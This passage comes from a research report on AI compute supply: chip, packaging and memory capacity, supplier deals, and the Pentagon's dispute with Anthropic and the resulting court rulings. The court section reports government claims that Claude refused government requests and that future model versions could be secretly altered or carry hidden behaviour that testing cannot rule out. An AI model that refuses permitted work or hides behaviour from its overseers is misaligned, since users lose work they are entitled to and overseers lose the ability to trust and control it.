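Volta is an even younger supplier. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* that Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Volta in early August, about a week after Volta's launch. Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*, says the company is seven months old and compares Anthropic's purchases to a hedging strategy. Volta is a risky hedge, because a new cloud company has no record of delivering on time. It is also less certain than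 Lambda to supply Nvidia's chips, because the known terms cover price and length more than hardware.

Nvidia has become stricter about which companies it supports. Kress said in November that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective", and Patience reports that Nvidia's commitments apply only once a cloud has its own financing and capacity in operation. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds already yielded about 15 percent, a sign that lenders saw a real risk of default. If Nvidia withholds a guarantee from a company such as Nscale, Anthropic could lose planned capacity even if Nvidia never refuses to sell it chips.

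### Whether Nvidia gains from having many buyers

In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) thinks the stricter policy is a mistake. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and other hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the October quarter, while developing chips to replace them. Specialist clouds, developers and other businesses bought the remaining $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year before. Tunguz argues that these smaller buyers are Nvidia's best defence because they have no chips of their own to use instead. Kress similarly said in August that the large market beyond the hyperscalers had no interest in custom chips.

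A single winner among the developers would also be bad for Nvidia, because the winner could demand lower prices and would buy enough chips to justify designing its own. Such concentration could come quickly, according to Epoch AI's arithmetic. If OpenAI and Anthropic together used 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their capacity each year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five.

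Tunguz's argument has some weak points. He counts frontier developers among the buyers without competing chips, yet OpenAI is developing 10 gigawatts of custom processors with Broadcom. The specialist clouds also depend on a few large customers. Sean (2026) reports in *Customer Concentration, Explained* that in the September quarter one customer provided 30 percent of CoreWeave's revenue and a different customer provided 33 percent of Nebius's. The filings do not name these customers, but Microsoft and Meta both rent from specialist clouds. Some of the demand for Nvidia's chips that appears independent therefore comes from hyperscalers that are trying to replace those chips.

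So far Nvidia has not had to choose between large and small buyers. Hyperscalers' purchases grew 23 percent from the previous quarter and other customers' grew 18 percent, while Nvidia's gross margin barely changed. Nvidia has good reason to keep many buyers in business, but only up to a point, because each guarantee increases what it could lose in a downturn. Its conduct fits a company that wants several strong customers but will not rescue all of them.

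### AMD pays OpenAI in shares

AMD, with about 4.5 percent of the data-centre GPU market by Futurum's count, had to offer OpenAI better terms. When OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, AMD gave it warrants to buy up to 160 million of its shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the right to buy them in stages as it installs the chips and as AMD's share price rises, and the last stage requires a share price of $600.

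At that price the shares would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for them. The warrants are in effect a discount that grows with AMD's success, and AMD's other shareholders bear the cost because they end up owning a smaller share of the company. Nvidia pays cash for part of OpenAI and charges full price for its chips. Both arrangements reward the supplier and the developer when OpenAI grows, but AMD's also gives OpenAI a reason to want a strong competitor to Nvidia.

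AMD began shipping Helios, its first complete rack system, in the second half of 2026, and its customers include OpenAI, Meta and Oracle. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that AMD and other smaller chip suppliers were winning customers even before Huang left. Like Nvidia, AMD is also investing in a customer, putting $5 billion into Anthropic, which will run Claude on two gigawatts of AMD's GPUs.

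### Huawei supplies its competitors in China

Chinese developers have less choice because US export controls bar Nvidia from selling them its best chips. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to the research firm IDC, cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up 86 percent. That gave Nvidia 34 percent of the market and Huawei 28 percent, measured by number of chips, not computing power. Forkast puts Nvidia's share at only 8 percent, so the two figures probably measure different things.

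Chinese policy restricts Nvidia's sales too. In May 2026 the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but the deals stalled while the buyers waited for approval from their own government.

Like Google, Huawei both supplies AI developers and competes with them. It designs the Ascend chips, runs a cloud and trains its own Pangu models. It also sees some customers' work up close. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Huawei had sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips. The attempt failed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Ascend for inference.

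There is little public evidence that Huawei has held back chips to help Pangu. It probably has more to gain from selling them, because Pangu is not among China's leading models and each large customer makes Ascend's software more useful to the next. Its larger competitors are preparing alternatives anyway. Alibaba and Baidu both have chip businesses. Together with Huawei and the chip designer Cambricon, these businesses supply 95 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips other than GPUs.

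A developer such as DeepSeek, which has no chip business, is in a weaker position. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, analysts expect Chinese companies to take nearly all of China's AI accelerator market, with Huawei and Cambricon gaining most. DeepSeek would then have to buy mainly from Cambricon, which has no leading model, or from companies whose models compete with DeepSeek's.

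## The chip factories and memory makers behind every supplier

Developers outside China usually still depend on TSMC when they switch chip designers. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon compete for the same TSMC production lines. Amazon's Trainium3 uses TSMC's 3-nanometre manufacturing process, which Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Google also use, according to *Morgan Stanley Trims Amazon's 2027 Trainium3 Forecast to 2 Million Chips* (Faisal, 2026).

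Amazon has no plans to change factories. DIGITIMES's *CoWoS吃緊不找三星英特爾？* (2026) reported in December that a senior Amazon chip executive still preferred TSMC and other Taiwanese manufacturers to Samsung or Intel, and wanted them to expand faster. Samsung has won some AI orders, including a July 2025 agreement under which Tesla will pay it $16.5 billion to make a chip intended mainly for cars and robots. Groq also chose Samsung in 2023 to make its next inference chip. Neither chip is a substitute for the processors frontier developers use to train their models. Intel's best opportunity so far is in packaging processors that TSMC would still make.

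Moving a chip design to another factory is slow. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said it takes about five years for a customer to learn the new process, make test chips and wait for the factory to prepare capacity. Wei has an interest in making this sound hard, but Samsung and Intel have had strong reasons to show that it can be done faster.

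A rival factory would also need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines from ASML, which the memory makers need too. ASML plans to make more of them in 2028. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion, because it books equipment well ahead. By October it was describing equipment supply as tight, according to the transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*.

### How processor and memory become one chip

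Factories in at least two countries usually contribute to each AI chip.

1. TSMC prints many copies of the processor on a round silicon wafer and cuts them apart.
2. A memory maker stacks thin memory chips, often 8 or 12 high, and connects them with vertical wires that run through the silicon. The stack is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM.
3. TSMC sets the processor and several stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring.
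4. TSMC mounts the interposer on a substrate, a sturdier base that connects the package to a circuit board.

The last two steps are CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". They matter because a processor must exchange several terabytes of data a second with its memory, and the wiring on an ordinary circuit board is too coarse for that, as 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？* explains. The main version today, CoWoS-L, uses small silicon bridges where the pieces meet instead of one large silicon layer, which reduces warping and leaves room for more memory.

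Packaging lines are quicker to expand than processor factories, though their equipment alone takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). TSMC says that a new generation of processor technology takes five to seven years to go from development to mass production. It can add factories for an existing generation faster. In October 2026 it announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, planned for the first half of 2028.

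### Packaging capacity and who gets it

Wei said in July that packaging had become so tight that it "limits my customers' growth". The public figures for CoWoS capacity are estimates from analysts and the trade press. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. TechNews's *對手看不到車尾燈！* (2026) reports that the bank Mizuho raised its 2026 estimate from 120,000 to 140,000. Morgan Stanley expects 200,000 at the end of 2027, according to 快科技's *台积电订单排名出炉* (2026).

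Morgan Stanley has also estimated how many wafers customers will want. The figures below come from 华尔街见闻's account and cover whole years.

| Customer | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780,000 (56%) | 1,200,000 (45%) |
| All others | 604,000 (44%) | 1,482,000 (55%) |
| Total | 1,384,000 | 2,682,000 |

If TSMC's capacity rose steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month during 2027, it could process about 1.98 million that year. Other packaging companies might process some or all of the remaining 700,000 or so, a quarter of the demand, and the rest would go unmet. The estimate is rough because customers may be asking for more than they need.

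Part of the new demand comes from CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside AI chips. Morgan Stanley expects CPUs to increase AMD's use of CoWoS packaging in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share, as Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*. Nvidia's own Vera CPU will also need over 100,000 wafers for 5.75 million units, so Nvidia has to divide its packaging allocation between CPUs and GPUs.

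Other companies can relieve some of the pressure on TSMC's packaging capacity. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and the large clouds are turning to the packaging company Amkor and the chip manufacturer UMC. Intel offers a competing packaging method called EMIB-T. Wei welcomed Intel's method because a customer that finds packaging elsewhere can buy more processor wafers from TSMC. But in October he said he knew of no other company that could mass-produce packages as large as TSMC's biggest.

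### What a thousand extra wafers would add

The size of a package determines how many chips a CoWoS wafer yields. A lithography machine can print about 858 square millimetres at once. The interposer in TSMC's largest mass-produced packages is five times that size, about 4,290 square millimetres, or a square with sides of 65.5 millimetres. Twelve such squares just fit on a wafer 300 millimetres across, in rows of two, four, four and two.

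With 1,000 extra wafers a month, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A thousand wafers with 12 packages each make 12,000 packages. TSMC's packaging yield is above 98 percent, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, which leaves about 11,800 working chips a month, or 141,000 a year.
2. Jensen Huang told CNBC in September 2025 that 10 gigawatts of data centres would hold four to five million Nvidia GPUs. That is 2 to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the other equipment.
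3. A year's output of 141,000 chips would therefore fill 0.28 to 0.35 gigawatts of data centres.

A thousand wafers a month would therefore support roughly one more data centre the size of Colossus 1 every year. If TSMC adds 70,000 a month by the end of 2027 and uses them all for large AI chips, the extra output would fill 20 to 25 gigawatts a year. The real figure will be lower because CPUs and network chips need some of those wafers. Smaller packages would give more chips per wafer, and Morgan Stanley's figures for the Vera CPU imply up to about 57 per wafer. But newer GPUs draw more power than the ones Huang had in mind.

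The extra wafers are also useless without memory. Nvidia's current GPUs carry eight HBM stacks each, so 141,000 of them would need about 1.1 million stacks a year from suppliers that have already promised most of their output.

### The memory makers have sold years ahead

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have allotted all their 2027 output of HBM and DRAM, the ordinary memory from which they build HBM stacks, according to a DIGITIMES report summarised by 鲍 in *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”*. The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026) says Samsung and SK Hynix are sold out until 2029.

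SK Hynix told investors in October that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively" sold out through 2029, but this counted orders still under negotiation. It had signed long-term agreements with 14 customers for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. The usual term is five years, and some customers want longer. Customers pay deposits, which make bookings harder to abandon, and prices can follow the market within agreed limits.

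The ranking of the three HBM makers is changing. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that SK Hynix shipped 62 percent of the world's HBM in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21 percent and Samsung 17 percent. The broker Bernstein estimates that Samsung's HBM revenue passed SK Hynix's in the third quarter of 2026. In June, Lillian Chen (2026) had reported in *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027* that this might happen in 2027. A stronger Samsung makes SK Hynix easier for chip designers to replace, but that doesn't help them much while neither company has spare capacity.

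SK Hynix says its customers ask for more than twice as much memory as it can supply, and some may move from 12-layer stacks to 8-layer ones. An 8-layer stack needs a third fewer memory chips, so the same output can equip more processors. Each processor would have less memory than its designer had planned, unless the individual memory chips hold more.

### How TSMC decides whom to supply

TSMC starts with its customers' forecasts and compares them with forecasts from the cloud companies that will buy the finished chips. Wei said in July that he believed each customer was telling the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive plans to win. TSMC therefore sends its own staff to check whether American data centres are under construction and have power. It then works with customers to divide its wafers among CPUs, GPUs and custom AI chips.

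Like Nvidia's delivery rules, these checks favour developers whose suppliers have sites ready. A developer can therefore lose its place because its cloud supplier's construction runs late.

TSMC has kept price rises modest by the standards of the memory industry. Wei said a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase would drive customers out of business. The increase described in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* is too small to end a large shortage, so TSMC still has to choose between buyers.

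Wei said in July that TSMC had also avoided investing in its customers' customers. Four months later, its subsidiary bought a stake in Anthropic. There is no sign that Anthropic's suppliers got more wafers in return.

### Whether one designer's booking displaces another's

Factory output is nearly fixed within a single year, so wafers that go to one designer cannot go to another. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia and Apple still took most of TSMC's advanced capacity, although Amazon's chip unit had gained some at 3 nanometres. By December, Morgan Stanley had cut its 2027 forecast for Amazon's Trainium3 from 2.38 million chips to 2 million, partly because custom chips were competing for the 3-nanometre process. The growth it expected from 2026 to 2027 fell from 40 percent to 18 percent.

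That cut could hurt Anthropic, which relies heavily on Trainium. The cut is weaker evidence that a competitor's order displaced Amazon's, because Morgan Stanley also blamed shortages of components and data-centre equipment.

Memory is a clearer case of early buyers gaining at others' expense. 鲍 reports that buyers usually got 60 to 70 percent of the memory they wanted for 2027. The memory makers served cloud and AI companies first and cut allocations for phones and PCs. Some buyers did not know that the makers divided up the next year's output in July and August, and those who knew kept quiet so that fewer would apply. So far phone and PC makers have lost more than any AI developer.

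Over several years, early orders can increase total capacity. TSMC builds for demand it considers credible, and the upper limit of its 2026 capital budget rose from $56 billion in January to $64 billion in July. Nvidia's CoWoS use is expected to grow by 54 percent in 2027, even as its share falls. Nvidia's bookings may delay a competitor by a year, but they also help pay for the factories the competitor will use later.

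### A shock to one customer and a shock to all

When one customer loses access to TSMC, the others can use the capacity this frees. In September 2020, US export rules stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, which had provided about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue the year before. TSMC sold the capacity to other companies and kept growing, while Huawei had to rely on less advanced Chinese factories. A flaw in one company's chip design would have a similar effect on a smaller scale. The total supply of chips would hardly change, but developers that relied on that design would fall behind.

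An earthquake in Taiwan or a blockade of the island would affect Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon at the same time. Earthquakes have so far caused short interruptions. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its equipment running again within ten hours. A blockade could last for months and cut off fuel, nearly all of which Taiwan imports. South Korea is a second weak point, since SK Hynix and Samsung both make most of their HBM there.

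A long stoppage in chip deliveries would slow every developer's growth and change their ranking. Suppose one developer has two gigawatts of chips installed and two on order, while another has one installed and four on order. The second will lead by five gigawatts to four if every order arrives, but the first will stay ahead by two gigawatts to one if deliveries stop.

Google would be in the strongest position, because it could move chips from its other businesses to DeepMind. Much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned growth depends on contracts for chips that TSMC has yet to make. Anthropic's SpaceX capacity would be especially at risk, because SpaceX could give notice and take back chips that had become irreplaceable.

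### What new factories have changed

TSMC's factories in Arizona are the largest attempt to reduce the dependence on Taiwan. In July 2026 the company raised its planned investment there by $100 billion to $265 billion, but gave no firm schedule. The second Arizona factory is complete, and TSMC expects to start 3-nanometre production there in the third quarter of 2027. A 3-nanometre factory in Japan should follow in 2028. TSMC is also considering building in Texas.

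TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where it plans 13 advanced chip and packaging factories over the next several years, against five or six abroad. Managers said in January that a significant share of 2-nanometre capacity would eventually be in the United States, but that Taiwan would remain the main base, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. AsiaAI.FYI notes that some wafers made in Arizona may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Until Arizona can package them in large numbers, American factories will offer little protection against a blockade of Taiwan.

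Elon Musk wants to build a chip factory called Terafab. It could give SpaceX a supply that its competitors do not share, but TSMC is discussing whether it could use the plant's capacity, and TSMC's C.C. Wei insists that TSMC would have to run it. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites industry sources who thought TSMC's October statements showed it using its bargaining power more openly. If Musk accepts Wei's condition, Terafab will add capacity in the United States but not an independent manufacturer.

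## The Pentagon's action against Anthropic and its suppliers

In February 2026 the US government threatened to isolate Anthropic when Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told companies that supply the military to stop doing business with it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all supply the military, and Anthropic could hardly train or run Claude without them. A stoppage at TSMC, by contrast, would hurt every developer.

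### The contract dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks a target without a human decision.

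That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Judge Rita Lin recounts the negotiations in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

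On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei did not, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He added that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately.

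Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

### What the post and the designations covered

Hegseth's post went much further than the formal documents. "Any commercial activity" includes selling to Anthropic as well as buying from it. Read literally, the post barred Amazon from renting Trainium chips to Anthropic, Google from renting it TPUs and Nvidia from selling it GPUs.

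The designations restricted only what the Pentagon and its contractors could buy from Anthropic for military work. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) distinguished two of the designations by the laws they relied on. One used section 3252, a 2010 provision that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security systems. The other used section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. Under section 4713, an agency can refuse to contract with a supplier and bar its contractors from using that supplier in the agency's work (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026).

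| Measure | What it restricted | Effect on compute sales to Anthropic | Court result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Banned, if read literally | Unlawful, August 2026 |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic's products in national-security systems | None | Unlawful, August 2026 |
| Section 4713 designation | Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, including through contractors | None | Upheld, September 2026 |

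Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter covered their use of Claude only "as a direct part of" their Pentagon contracts. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the wider ban. Just Security, a legal journal, had pointed out that section 3252 is "not a sanctions authority", meaning it does not let the Pentagon cut a company off from private trade.

The ban could still have worked without legal force, because the Pentagon has wide discretion over whom it hires. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026), by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, warned contractors that the Pentagon could enforce the ban informally. Judge Lin agreed that it could do so by "quietly declining" to sign new contracts with companies that disobeyed. A contractor that lost business this way would struggle to prove why. The Pentagon never withdrew the order, and in March its lawyer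 told the court that the Pentagon would "take action as needed".

Hegseth was relying on the Pentagon's importance as a customer of companies that Anthropic also needed, whereas export controls make certain chip sales illegal. Musk claimed that he could take back Colossus 1 if Claude harmed humanity, a power that would give a private supplier similar leverage.

### What a full ban would have cost

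Under Hegseth's order, Anthropic would have lost most of its compute, since its main suppliers at the time, Amazon and Google, were military contractors. It had not yet rented anything from SpaceX, which is also a military contractor. A specialist cloud with no military customers could have rented Nvidia chips it already owned to Anthropic without breaking the order, but none was large enough to replace Amazon and Google.

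Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called the ban "a death blow" in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes in Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) described Nvidia's chips as vital to Anthropic's survival.

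The suppliers would have lost a large customer too, but they could have offered the machines to other developers, as TSMC did with Huawei's capacity in 2020. Amazon had recently agreed to invest in OpenAI, which also planned to use Trainium, and Google could have used the TPUs for Gemini. A ban aimed at Anthropic would therefore have left more compute for its competitors.

### What suppliers and rivals did

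Anthropic's largest backers were cautious at first. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia did not respond when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked them about the ban. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had met Hegseth while the designation was still a threat. According to Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side, although Anthropic was the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips. One investor told Semafor that speaking up might make matters worse.

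On 4 March the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, sent a letter expressing concern (Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026)). The letter allowed these companies to object without confronting Hegseth individually.

After the designation became formal, Google, Amazon and Microsoft assured customers that they would keep offering Claude outside defence work, The Decoder reported. Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that the designation allowed this. Amazon also offered to help military customers switch to other models on its cloud, so it could keep hosting their work without Claude. These assurances did not address the sale of compute to Anthropic.

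Microsoft went further than the other two by filing a brief in California on 10 March that asked for a temporary block on the designation (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft argued that the Pentagon was using a policy meant for foreign adversaries against an American company in a contract dispute, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft takes Anthropic's side in DOD fight* (2026). It also had its own business to protect, and warned of "substantial and wide-ranging costs and risks" for companies that had built products on Anthropic's models, as quoted by GeekWire.

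OpenAI both objected to the designation and gained from the dispute. On the day of Hegseth's post, it announced its own agreement for classified work with the Pentagon, but said the Pentagon should not label Anthropic a risk (Reuters). In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". Some defence contractors told employees to switch from Claude to alternatives such as OpenAI's models. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

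### The arguments in court

The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on software whose maker decides what the software will refuse to do. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had blocked government users' requests more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation already under way. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception, which there may not be time to do in combat.

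Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during an operation. The government later focused on future versions, which it said Anthropic could secretly alter to reflect its own moral views. It also argued that ending its own contracts with Anthropic would not be enough, because other contractors could still use Claude in their work for the military.

Anthropic replied that it could not change Claude, shut it down or see what users asked it once the model was on military systems. The Pentagon and cloud providers tested every new version before using it. The refusals the government cited involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had confirmed that the company did not object to the overseas operation.

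Anthropic's restrictions had applied for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret security clearance. Amodei had offered to help the military move to another supplier. Anthropic therefore argued that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, but instead imposed a much wider punishment because the company had criticised it in public.

The two sides disagree most sharply about future versions of Anthropic's models. Testing makes secret changes harder, but it cannot rule out hidden behaviour in a large model from any developer. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other developers', so the government's case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether it could trust the company.

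### Two courts reach different results

On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The court acknowledged that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

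Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms, and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close" to agreement on a new contract. She held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction, though the Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude.

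On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk in its systems.

The rulings conflict partly because the statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", whereas section 4713 covers "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. A domestic company with restrictive terms fits the broader definition more easily. But the courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions, and had given the company a fair chance to respond.

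On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government.

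For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. The September ruling does not revive the ban on other business with Anthropic, but some contractors may stop that business anyway. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. The ruling could also make cloud companies more careful, since the Pentagon might apply the same broad definition of risk to them.

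### Whether the suppliers protected Anthropic

No supplier is known to have cut Anthropic's compute because of the dispute. Judge Lin held that any company that did business with both Anthropic and the Pentagon between Hegseth's post and her March injunction was violating his order. Amazon and Google therefore violated it for nearly four weeks, but there is no public sign that the Pentagon penalised either.

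Suppliers expanded their business with Anthropic. Google signed its cloud contract in March, followed by Amazon in April and SpaceX in May. The Amazon and SpaceX deals carried less risk because they came after the injunction. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also bought more of Anthropic's shares in November, two months after the Pentagon won in the appeals court.

Judge Lin described harm to Anthropic's sales. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Lost sales could eventually have affected its compute too, because Anthropic owes its cloud suppliers minimum payments whatever it earns.

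The suppliers' investments in Anthropic gave them a reason to resist the Pentagon's action, but the size of a stake did not predict who spoke out. Amazon had invested far more than Microsoft, yet Jassy stayed out of the dispute while Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Microsoft probably did so more because its own products depend on Claude than because it owns shares in Anthropic. Investors can also press a developer to give way. Some told Reuters that they were frustrated with Amodei for antagonising Pentagon officials.

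The Pentagon's own dependence on the cloud companies may have protected Anthropic more. Maven, a military system that uses Claude to help combine incoming intelligence into a single picture for troops, runs on Amazon's cloud. To enforce Hegseth's ban in full, the Pentagon would have had to be willing to drop Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia together. It could more credibly have threatened a smaller supplier that needed military contracts and was easier to replace.

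## Rivals that sold each other capacity in other industries

Anthropic kept its suppliers through the dispute with the Pentagon, but the largest AI supply contracts date only from 2025 and 2026, so they have had little time to go wrong. Companies in satellite launch, smartphones and medicine depended on a competitor's capacity before then. Elon Musk compared renting out compute with launching competitors' satellites, while the comparisons with smartphones and medicine are this report's own.

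Four questions help to judge how much such a case can reveal about AI compute:

- How long would the customer need to replace the supplier? A threat to withhold capacity is strongest when replacement takes much longer than the notice period.
- How fast is the market growing? In a slow market a customer can lose a year and recover, but in a fast one it may fall too far behind.
- What does the supplier learn from the work, and can it use that knowledge in its own products?
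- Could one company take most of the market? If so, a supplier might give up a customer's payments for a better chance of winning.

### SpaceX launches satellites for OneWeb and Amazon

In May 2026 Musk wrote that SpaceX launches "hundreds of satellites for competitors with fair terms and pricing", as Willison quotes him. Two of SpaceX's launch customers, OneWeb and Amazon, compete with its satellite internet service, Starlink. Musk promised to provide compute in the same way to AI companies that were taking steps to make their AI good for humanity.

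OneWeb, a British company, had launched 428 of its planned 648 satellites on 13 Russian Soyuz rockets by early 2022, according to Spaceflight Now's *OneWeb signs with SpaceX to resume launching internet constellation*. It was about to launch 36 more when Russia invaded Ukraine. The head of Russia's space agency then demanded a guarantee that no military would use the satellites and told the British government to give up its shares in OneWeb. OneWeb's board rejected both demands, according to Via Satellite's *OneWeb to Resume Launches with SpaceX* (2022). The company lost its six remaining Soyuz launches, and the 36 satellites were stuck at the launch site in Kazakhstan.

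OneWeb signed a contract with SpaceX on 21 March 2022, less than three weeks after the cancelled launch. It had hardly any choice. Foust explains in *The launch market squeeze* that four new large rockets were running late and the last of the older Atlas V rockets already had buyers. Only SpaceX had spare capacity, partly because it was its own largest customer. Its commercial sales chief, Tom Ochinero, said he could "bump off" Starlink flights when another customer needed a rocket.

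OneWeb also hired the commercial arm of India's space agency. SpaceX flew its first OneWeb mission in December 2022, and by March 2023 OneWeb had enough satellites in orbit for global coverage. SpaceX and OneWeb have kept working together. SatNews' *Amazon Leo Scheduled to Launch 40 Satellites on ULA Vulcan Rocket* (2026) also reported that OneWeb's owner, Eutelsat, was preparing 32 more satellites for a SpaceX launch on 30 November.

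SpaceX gave a competitor access when nobody else could. It is harder to judge whether the terms were fair, because the companies kept them confidential. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, from unnamed sources, that SpaceX had asked competitors to share their spectrum rights before it agreed to launch their satellites. These rights determine which radio frequencies a satellite network may use. SpaceX replied that it cannot force such a deal on anyone or demand unfair terms, because government bodies must approve it (Lennighan, 2024, *SpaceX accused of forcing spectrum-sharing deals*).

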